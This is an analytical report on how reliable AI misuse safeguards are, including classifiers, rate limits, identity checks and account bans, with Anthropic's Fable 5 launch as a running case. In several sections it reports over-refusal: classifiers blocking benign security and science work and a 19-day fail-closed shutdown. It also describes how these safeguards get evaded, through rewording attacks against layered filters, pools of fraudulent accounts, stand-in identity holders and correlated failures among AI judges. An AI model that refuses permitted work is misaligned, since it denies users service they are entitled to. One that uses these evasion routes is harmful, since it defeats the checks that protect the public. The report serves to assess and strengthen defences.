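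A provider can avoid this by holding back each batch until the classifier has scored it. The user waits slightly longer but never receives a batch that triggers a block. Earlier batches can still get through if they seemed harmless when scored. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the rest of the answer was dangerous, because otherwise it would flag every harmless answer that began the same way.

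The replay test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, and the paper acknowledges that this may understate how often attacks succeed. An assessor who needs the classifier to stop a short answer would have to count late flags as failures. When the model operates software by itself, the check must finish even earlier, before a harmful command runs.

Checking a response afterwards is easier than blocking it in time. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. That false-positive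 rate would be hard to accept in a blocking classifier, since it is twenty times the share of traffic that the January system refused, but here a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. The method can help against a campaign that lasts for weeks, but it cannot block the response it assesses.

### Strong enough to prevent the harm

Some of Anthropic's classifiers let the conversation continue when they fire. On most interfaces, Anthropic passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This limits the help a user can get without cutting it off, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm the remaining help could do.

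The company argues that because the classifiers fired consistently in all its cyber capability tests, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gives attackers nothing extra. This supports crediting the classifiers with protection against attacks that need Fable 5.1's additional skill, but not against attacks that Opus 4.8 can already assist. Protection against those depends on Opus 4.8's own safeguards.

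The fallback model can also change. At launch in June, Anthropic sent biology requests to Opus 4.8, but by August it was sending them to the newer Opus 5, which the company considers less capable than Fable 5 in biology. Each time a provider upgrades the fallback model, someone needs to recheck that its answers are safe enough.

### When the classifier itself is down

A safeguard fails closed if it stops the flow when it breaks down, and fails open if it lets the flow continue. Engineers often choose a feed valve that fails closed by springing shut when it loses power. If a classifier fails closed, the model answers nobody until the classifier is running again, whereas if it fails open, the model answers everybody without checking.

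Anthropic requires its customers' dangerous machinery to fail safe, but its descriptions of its own classifiers do not appear to specify what happens when one stops responding. Cunningham and colleagues do report that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during development, and they warn that configuration errors can defeat even a perfect classifier. Traffic can also flow without a classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

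How much the choice matters depends on how good the classifier is. Assume that it is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If it misses 5% of prohibited exchanges when running and fails open, the overall failure probability is:

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.051

If a classifier misses a large share of harmful requests, outages that let requests through unchecked about 0.1% of the time add little to the risk. If it misses only 0.1%, the same outages double the failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.002. A provider that claims a very reliable classifier therefore has more reason to make it fail closed, blocking all requests during an outage, or at least to send them to a weaker model. The calculation assumes that attackers do not know when the classifier is down.

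A cascade can also fail partially, as when the probe works but the second classifier does not respond. If the software then blocks everything the probe has escalated, refusals rise about 110-fold, from 0.05% of traffic to 5.5%. If it lets everything through, the cascade blocks nothing. Using the probe's score alone is a compromise, but the provider would need to measure how well that works before claiming it as a safeguard. A classifier that keeps running but gives everything a low score is worse, because neither fail-open nor fail-closed software will detect the failure.

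### Why most blocks can be wrong

A low refusal rate can easily mislead people about how often the blocks are right. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 5,000 of the others, or 0.05%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited exchanges | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted exchanges | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
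| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 blocks, about 2%, are correct, because permitted exchanges vastly outnumber prohibited ones. If there were 1,000 prohibited exchanges and the classifier caught the same share of them, about 16% of blocks would be correct, even though the classifier had not improved.

The probability of failure on demand is calculated from the top row alone. The classifier misses 5 of 100 prohibited exchanges, so its failure probability is 0.05 whether it wrongly blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges or none. A provider can see from production traffic how often the classifier refuses, but not how many prohibited exchanges it missed, unless there is another way to find them.

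In the example, the classifier makes about 53 wrong blocks for every correct one. That is probably acceptable when the correct block prevents help with a biological weapon, but not when it only prevents some extra spam. The classifier would also be a poor basis for automatic bans, since nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent.

### Pressure on the threshold

A plant engineer sets a tank's trip point by working out how much more liquid will enter before the valve closes. For most of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues instead started from the rate of false alarms they would tolerate. They chose a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and that threshold determined the detection rate.

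User complaints about wrong blocks push the risk-reduction factor down. In the example above, suppose the provider loosens the threshold so that wrong blocks fall from 5,000 to 2,500 and the classifier catches 90 prohibited exchanges instead of 95. Thousands of people find the product less annoying. Misses double from five to ten, which cuts the risk-reduction factor from 20 to 10, but probably nobody notices, because the people who got prohibited answers do not complain.

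Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with deliberately cautious classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. SC Media reported that security researchers complained the model was blocking benign work. The safeguards also disrupted independent testing. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

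On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the United States imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admits that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

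In August, an update made the biology safeguards less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, rather than simply moving the threshold. Better training can reduce false alarms without increasing misses, which a looser threshold normally cannot do. But the company says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. An assessor would need the miss rate before and after the update to know whether the credit given to the earlier classifier still applied.

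### Rules that the text cannot settle

Rules in Anthropic's usage policy vary widely in how much of a breach shows up in the exchange itself:

| Rule | What the exchange shows | What else determines a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No erotic chats | The chat itself | Almost nothing |
| No ransomware | The request and the code | Little, though defenders also study malicious code |
| No searching for vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation | The software and the request | Whether the owner agreed |
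| No tracking people without their consent | Location data and a request to analyse it | Whether the people agreed |
| No training other AI models on the answers without permission | Perhaps ordinary questions | What the customer does with the answers later |
| A qualified person must review medical recommendations before patients rely on them | A draft recommendation | What happens after the model has answered |

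A classifier's measured detection rate may be good evidence of how well it enforces the rules at the top of the table. But even a perfect reading of the text can't establish whether the rules at the bottom will be followed, because that depends on later events, such as whether a nurse reviews the recommendation after the model writes it.

Intent is similarly hard to judge. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious researcher can describe the same work in the same words. People can also lie about their intentions or credentials. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

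Misuse can occur without any single exchange breaking a rule. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but on review, the policy allowed each individual request. In four of the sessions, the testers eventually obtained an exploit, with a less capable model supplying the decisive parts. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time could have applied its rules correctly and still failed to prevent the harm. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, look for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

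When the text doesn't show whether a user is authorised, a provider can test for something related that it does show. Fable 5.1's classifiers allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code but block them in compiled programs, the form in which software runs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The form of the code is easy to detect and is some evidence of authorisation, but the rule can block an honest researcher who has only the compiled program and allow an attacker who has stolen the source code.

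The provider can also block the whole activity. On Fable 5, Anthropic planned to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Lawful users then lose the service unless the provider can identify them.

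## Rate limits, identity checks and account termination

Rate limits, identity checks and account termination act on an account, while a blocking classifier acts on a single exchange. Rate limits cap how much the account can request, identity checks restrict who may hold it, and termination closes it.

| Mechanism | What it measures | When it acts | What the user can do | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
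| Rate limit | Number of requests or amount of text | During use, once the account reaches its cap | Wait, pay for more, or spread requests over several accounts | Engineered |
| Identity check | Match between a document and a face, or a company's details | Before access, or partway through use | Forge, buy or borrow an identity | Engineered at the point of entry, administrative afterwards |
| Account termination | Signs of past violations | After detection | Appeal, or open another account | Engineered against further use of the same account, otherwise a deterrent |

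### Capping the quantity

A rate limit restricts an account's use much as a flow restrictor, such as a plate with a small hole in it, limits how much a pipe carries. The software counts requests, or the amount of text, and refuses more once the account reaches its cap. It doesn't detect misuse, so a question about nerve gas counts toward the cap in the same way as a question about cooking.

Unlike the plate, which is passive, a rate limit is an active measure, though about the simplest one a provider can have. It is an engineered control because the counter normally runs on the provider's servers, where users cannot change it. The conveyor belt is not, because a supervisor can speed it up again.

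The provider can still change the cap, and it often has commercial reasons to. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they could keep using it by buying credits. If customers can pay to exceed a cap, it controls cost and congestion. To count a rate limit as a safeguard, an assessor would want a cap that customers can't pay to raise and that is based on how much use a particular harm requires.

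A rate limit does nothing against a harm that takes only one answer, because even the lowest cap a customer would tolerate allows one answer. It helps more against harms that need volume, such as writing a different fraudulent email to each of a million people. It can also slow down the search for a jailbreak, which may take thousands of attempts. At 200 requests a day per account, someone who needs 10,000 attempts needs 50 days with one account, or one day with 50 accounts.

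The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the cap:

total use = number of accounts × daily cap × days each account stays open

Suppose a scheme needs a million exchanges, each account is capped at 200 a day, and the provider closes each account after 10 days. Each account yields 2,000 exchanges, so the scheme needs 500 accounts. Halving the cap raises that to 1,000 accounts. How much this hinders the scheme depends on how difficult and expensive accounts are to get.

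Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates what can happen when accounts are cheap. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

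The fraudulent accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. An employee who sends Claude 30 requests every working day reaches that number in about a month, so a cap low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also have stopped many ordinary customers. Some accounts were used more heavily, and a cap might have slowed those down. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through only hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 each.

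A provider could instead cap the combined use of linked accounts, but it would first have to identify them. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A limit that relies on inferences from signs like these involves more than counting, and its reliability depends on how well the provider detects the links.

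### Checking who holds the account

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. According to its page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, as part of routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user must then provide a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, digital licences or student cards. The user may also have to take a live selfie with a phone, and anyone representing an organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number.

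An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example when it reviews an appeal. A user who fails because of a blurry photo or an expired document gets several more attempts.

An identity check provides evidence of who someone is, but not of what they will ask for. A person with a valid passport can pass the check and type a forbidden request a minute later, and the check won't block it. The check can still reduce misuse by keeping out people the provider doesn't want to serve, and it can make a ban harder to escape if the provider refuses to accept the same person twice. People may also behave better when the provider knows their names, but this deters forbidden requests rather than blocking them.

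An identity check is an engineered control because the account doesn't work without an acceptable document. But someone else can pass the check for the user, just as a sober friend can defeat an alcohol ignition lock. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes a trade in synthetic documents and stand-in account holders that has developed around Claude's check.

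An identity check affects only the users who are required to complete it. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the check applies to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and that it is meant to let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. Used this way, the check happens only after another system has flagged an account, so it cannot catch anyone that system misses.

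Suppose a check covers 30% of the accounts that attackers open and blocks 90% of those. It stops 27% of the attackers' accounts, so its probability of failure is 0.73 and it cuts successful entries by a factor of about 1.4, well short of the tenfold reduction required of a protection layer. Even a perfect check would have to cover 90% of attackers' accounts to achieve that.

Coverage can also vary by product. Techzine reported in June that the identity clause in Anthropic's new privacy policy covered the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) but not the Team and Enterprise plans or the API, which lets other software use the model. The networks of fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns used the API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic has since added checks on businesses, so the gap may be smaller.

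### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls of June 2026 suddenly required Anthropic to enforce a rule based on its users' nationality. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

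The order took effect immediately. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users because, it later explained, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

The identity checks Anthropic had started in April were little help in enforcing a rule about nationality. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most American states don't print citizenship on a driving licence, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one. Anthropic had also checked only a small share of its users, and it probably could not have collected passports from the rest in one evening.

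Techzine suggested that the new identity clause might be a way to bring the models back. The timing made this plausible, but the plans for identity checks predated the order, and Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the policy change was unrelated to the two models. Anthropic's remedy was its new classifier, not an identity check. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier, after the government approved them on 26 June.

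Anthropic failed closed, blocking American customers from the models along with the foreign customers covered by the order. For the Americans, the shutdown was a spurious trip that lasted 19 days. A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving the permitted ones. To claim credit for an identity check, a provider has to show that the check establishes the specific fact the rule depends on before the rule needs enforcing. Age, nationality, place of residence and company ownership are separate facts, and few documents prove all of them.

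### Suspensions after Russian passports

Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude depend mainly on location. Its list of supported countries leaves out Russia and China. The list does not mention individual users' citizenship, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). The article reported in late October on users who had lost their accounts right after uploading a Russian passport.

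One of them said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban. He received no explanation. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. One in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, which attributed the ban to "a large number of signals" that its automated systems had detected and its staff had reviewed. The letter did not specify what he had done wrong.

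Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), published on 30 October, found no independent evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans, and nobody had authenticated the letter. Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints by then. It offers only a general explanation: it may ban an account after verification for various reasons, including repeated violations of its usage policy or terms of service. In June, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* had also listed creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18 as reasons.

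The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's software may treat a Russian passport as a sign that someone is in Russia, which would be wrong for the many Russians who live abroad. Or the company may already have suspected these accounts, perhaps because of how they connected, and asked for a document when a ban was already likely. Meduza mentions reports from early October of blocks on people who hid their location with a VPN. If Anthropic mostly checks accounts it has already flagged, many bans will follow checks regardless of which passport the user submits.

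It isn't possible to tell from the complaints which explanation is right. People who passed with a Russian passport had little reason to post about it, so nobody outside the company knows how many there were. Results for Chinese passports were mixed, which suggests that Anthropic does not simply ban nationals of every unsupported country. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a user whom Anthropic approved on 31 October then shut out after a second review on 12 November, while others with Chinese passports kept their access. A new version of the policy took effect that same day. It makes people and businesses in unsupported areas ineligible, along with overseas companies controlled from those areas.

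If the man in New Zealand described his situation accurately and had broken no other rule, his ban was a spurious trip. His case also makes the control harder to classify. If the ban followed within seconds of the upload, an employee probably didn't look at the passport first. Either staff had reviewed other signals earlier, which would make the control closer to an alarm with an operator, or software closed the account by itself, which would make it an active measure.

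### Closing the account

A provider has to detect misuse before it can terminate an account for it. It may rely on alarms from the classifier that blocks requests, in which case termination is less independent of the classifier than it looks, or it may review stored conversations, payment details or connections. Reviewing conversations afterwards requires keeping them, which is partly why Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days of data retention.

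Closing an account prevents only its future use. Drawing on Anthropic's share prospectus, *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, reports that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion. Most of this use may have been harmless in itself, such as ordinary programming from an unsupported country, but the figures show that detection often comes after customers have used the service heavily.

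The number of bans has grown quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
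|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

A nearly eightfold rise within half a year could mean that Anthropic got much better at finding violations, that Claude had more users, that more of them broke the rules, or that a few networks opened many accounts. The count may also include more kinds of violations than before. The first report mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the later ones add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

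Calculating a miss rate would require the number of violators whom the company did not ban, which these figures don't include. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, so it would have missed 5% of violating accounts if there were 12 million of them, and 90% if there were 114 million. A risk assessment would also require knowing how often a ban came in time to prevent a particular harm, because a thousand bans for spam don't show whether the company stopped an intrusion in time.

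The reversals are no better as a measure of wrongful bans, because about 11 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts never produced an appeal. The 42,000 reversals equal 0.37% of all bans, but that figure counts only the mistakes that were appealed and corrected. Some people who didn't appeal knew they were guilty, but others may have been innocent and either decided that a free account wasn't worth the trouble or failed to get through the process. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it could be higher if reviewers often turn down good appeals.

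A reversal doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake, because the account holder may have supplied new information. Some appeals decided in one half-year also concern bans from the previous one. The rise in reversals from 3.3% to 10.6% of appeals could reflect more wrongful bans, more generous reviewers or a better appeals process.

A wrongful ban can be hard to define. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who had kept his account for over a year, despite the rule against using Claude there. Anthropic then banned him because its systems judged that he was under 18. He found this absurd, and said he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese. The stated reason was apparently false, but the account did break a different rule. An audit of the user's eligibility would count the ban as correct, while an audit of the age detector would count it as an error.

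To estimate either rate, a provider would need people to carefully examine a random sample of both banned and open accounts. Without such a sample, the published totals show that Anthropic closes a lot of accounts, but they can't be turned into a probability of failure on demand.

### Coming back through another account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems detected a ChatGPT account that had violated the company's usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account after employees reviewed it. On 10 February 2026, the woman who had held it killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24 (2026) reported that she had a second account by then. OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that she had somehow evaded its systems for keeping banned users from returning, and that it found the second account only after police named her.

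The first account had included scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan. It later changed its rules on contacting the police and said it would report the same account under the new ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

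OpenAI detected the misuse and banned the first account, which stayed closed. But the person got back on the service with a second account, and OpenAI did not discover this on its own. It is much less clear whether an effective ban would have changed anything. The contents of the second account were not public when OpenAI disclosed its existence, and closing an account doesn't prevent violence offline. A report to the police can lead to action against the person as well as the account, but it depends on people at the company and then at the police, so it is a procedural measure. Companies routinely report some offences. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

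The distillation campaigns show the same weakness on an industrial scale. The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls these pools "hydra clusters" because when it bans one account, another takes over the traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to recognise. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

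Each ban removes only a tiny part of such a network's capacity. Banning 1,000 accounts out of 20,000 cuts capacity by 5% until the network replaces them. To do more, the provider has to close accounts faster than the network can open them, or find the whole network at once. To find whole networks, Anthropic has built tools that detect coordinated activity across accounts. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

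Stricter verification makes each new account more expensive. If it costs $100 to hire someone with a real passport to pass the identity check, a pool of 24,000 accounts costs $2.4 million. Most email fraudsters couldn't afford that, but a company that wants to copy a leading AI model might well pay it.

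## Independence between layers of enforcement

Providers usually run several of these mechanisms at once. The model refuses some prohibited requests, a classifier blocks others, and software bans accounts that keep trying. Risk assessors can multiply the mechanisms' failure rates only if the mechanisms fail for unrelated reasons, and some pairs plainly fail for related ones.

### Independence in both directions

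The Process Improvement Institute (2020), a process safety consultancy, requires that no single failure disable two protection layers and that the initiating event disable none. A layer includes everything it needs to work, such as the tubing that connects a gauge to its pipe. Primatech gives no credit to a safeguard that needs a utility like electricity if losing that utility starts the accident.

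For a classifier, the equivalent parts are the servers it runs on, the software that passes text to it, the written rules behind its training data, and the staff who set its threshold. Two classifiers with different names may share all of these.

Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) also requires each layer to be independent of conditional modifiers, the other probabilities an analyst multiplies in, such as the chance that someone is nearby. An assessment of AI misuse might assume that one in ten people who get a dangerous answer could act on it. But people skilled enough to get past a classifier are probably better than average at using what they get, so multiplying that figure by the classifier's failure rate would understate the risk.

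### The effect of one shared cause

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple formula for two layers with a shared weakness:

combined failure = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both layers when they have to act, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each layer fails independently when the common cause is absent. If q₁ and q₂ are both 0.05 and q_cc is 0, the probability that both layers fail is 0.0025. If q_cc is 0.02, that probability rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 0.022.

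| Arrangement, each layer at 0.05 | Combined failure probability | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no common cause | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Two layers, common cause of 0.02 | 0.022 | 45 |
| Three layers, common cause of 0.02 | 0.020 | 50 |
| Two layers, common cause of 0.01 | 0.012 | 80 |

Adding a third layer hardly lowers the overall failure probability, but halving the probability of a common-cause failure nearly halves the overall probability too. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, derives the same formula for AI detectors and concludes that no number of extra layers can guarantee a failure probability below that of the common cause. *SAGE* lists training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as likely common causes.

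Testing one layer at a time can't reveal a common cause of failure or separate its effects from the layer's own failures. If each layer's measured failure rate of 0.05 already includes the common cause of 0.02, the combined failure rate is 0.021, so it makes little difference here whether the measured rate includes the common cause. The presence of the common cause matters much more.

### What the enforcement layers share

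The same company usually builds both a model's own refusals and the external classifier, often from related models and the same written policy, so the two layers are less independent than they appear. Anthropic's probe is tied even more closely to the model it guards, because it reads that model's activations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models. Each of three filters that examined only the prompt blocked the same share of attacks on both models. A probe that read the model's middle layers blocked none of one set of attack prompts on one model and 49% on the other. Upgrading a model may therefore change how well both its refusals and its probe work.

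Process engineers have a similar problem with a plant's ordinary control system, which runs the process and also prevents some accidents. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains that the international standard IEC 61511 lets them credit this system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. A similar cap would make sense for a model's refusals, since the same model would write the harmful answer if it didn't refuse.

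Input and output classifiers see different text, which gives them some independence. But Anthropic generated the training examples for its original pair from a single constitution. If the constitution overlooks a dangerous topic, neither classifier has learned to block it. This failure is systematic, meaning it comes from the design and recurs under the same conditions, so a user who finds the gap can use it repeatedly.

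The dependence is stronger between a classifier and an account ban, because the classifier's flag often triggers the ban. If the classifier misses 5% of prohibited requests and the ban software fails to act on 10% of flags, the combined failure probability is 0.05, not the 0.005 obtained by multiplying the two rates, because a missed request produces no flag to trigger the ban. The ban does reduce later attempts by people the classifier has caught.

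An identity check and a ban both depend on the provider knowing who holds the account. Someone can get around both by hiring a stand-in to pass the check and another after a ban. A rate limit and a classifier are more independent of each other, because disguising a request may get it past the classifier but doesn't change the number of requests. However, a large pool of accounts gets around both the rate limit and the bans.

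Layers can also share staff. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that one AI system judging 560 dangerous actions sent 47 of them to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. The share of dangerous actions missed was 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody stopped any of them. When several layers send their difficult cases to the same review team, a backlog there weakens all of them at once.

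### Users who set out to defeat the safeguards

A burglar who cuts the power before breaking in may disable the alarm and the electric locks together. Similarly, when a user attacks an AI model's safeguards, the wording of the request both places a demand on the classifier and causes it to fail. On a strict reading of the independence criterion, the classifier receives no credit because the initiating event has disabled it.

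That reading is probably too strict. Losing power always disables a pump that runs on it, but a user who tries to defeat a classifier may fail. The classifier's performance still depends on what kind of event starts the scenario, so an assessor should separate users who type a forbidden request in plain words from those who keep rewording it until it works. Only the second group impairs the classifier, and a miss rate measured on plain requests does not reliably predict how often it will miss theirs.

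An attacker can also make separate layers fail together. Pumps and valves can fail together without anyone looking for a weakness they share, but an attacker can deliberately look for wording that gets past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this point to earlier work on computer security, which treated the adversary as the common cause of failure. In a 2025 study by the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, McKenzie and colleagues found that attackers could overcome layered filters.

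Several layers can still be harder to beat than one. On the more weakly protected of their two models, Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, 65% against the best of six safeguards, and 57% against all six together. Combining the results of separate attacks on each safeguard had predicted 47%, so the six together achieved less than half of the expected improvement over the best one. A seventh safeguard, a guard classifier, let through only 3% of attacks by itself. With all seven in place, 2% got through, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

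### Guarding a model with the same model

McDermid and colleagues at York, who split engineered controls into conventional and AI-based ones, also warn against using a copy of a model to check that model's answers. A misleading request that gets the model to help may well get the copy to approve the answer. Nguyen and Torok, writing for the Electric Power Research Institute, describe a similar concern in the nuclear industry, that one software fault could disable several safety systems that use identical components.

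Yang measured how much AI guards overlap, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Several AI models and a conventional layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules checked each action.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
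| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both AI judges in the table came from Anthropic, but pairing models from different companies added little independence. Yang converts each pair's joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. Pairs of Anthropic models were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of a DeepSeek model with an Anthropic or OpenAI model to 1.31 to 1.43. Combining fixed rules with one AI judge gave 1.80 to 2.13.

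The overlap can also be expressed as a correlation, ρ, between the two layers' misses. For layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The median correlation between Yang's AI judges was 0.34. If two layers each miss 5% of requests and their misses correlate that strongly, both will miss the same request about 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. The common cause of 0.02 in the earlier example had a similar effect, but the correlation can be measured without identifying a cause.

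Better models may not make layers of enforcement more independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

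Even models that don't share a design will fail together on some requests, because those requests are hard for any system that reads language. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures among AI judges to difficult cases, depending on the method of calculation. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that difficulty accounts for 71% of the correlation between safeguards on one model and 34% on the other. Where difficulty is the main cause, buying a classifier from another company won't prevent most of the joint failures.

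A model can catch some of its own mistakes, as Claude does in Anthropic's self-assessment method. This makes such a check worth using, but it doesn't justify multiplying the check's miss rate by those of other layers as if the layers failed independently.

### Guards that do not depend on AI

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) extends to AI the practice of surrounding a hard-to-analyse component with simpler ones. An AI-based guard may sit closest to the model, but a simpler system should guard it in turn, and engineers should be able to build and test the last guard by conventional means. The safety of the whole system then depends much less on assumptions about the AI's behaviour.

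*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example in which a language model plans how a robot should stack blocks. A separate program checks every plan against fixed rules and approves only plans that obey the rules and reach the goal. The model's misunderstandings don't affect this program, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan, however often the model proposes one.

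A conventional guard of this kind needs rules that cover what can go wrong. "No more than 100 requests" and "this agent may not delete files" are easy to write as rules, but "do not help anyone build a chemical weapon" is not, because a program would have to understand what the text means. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards need AI to perceive what is happening. Yang's fixed rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in an area they were not designed for, so their independence from the AI judges was of limited use there.

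A provider can most easily use conventional guards to limit what an account or agent can do. For example, if an AI agent has no access to a company's payment system, a request can't make the agent transfer money even if it gets past every classifier. The provider will probably still need AI to judge what a conversation is about.

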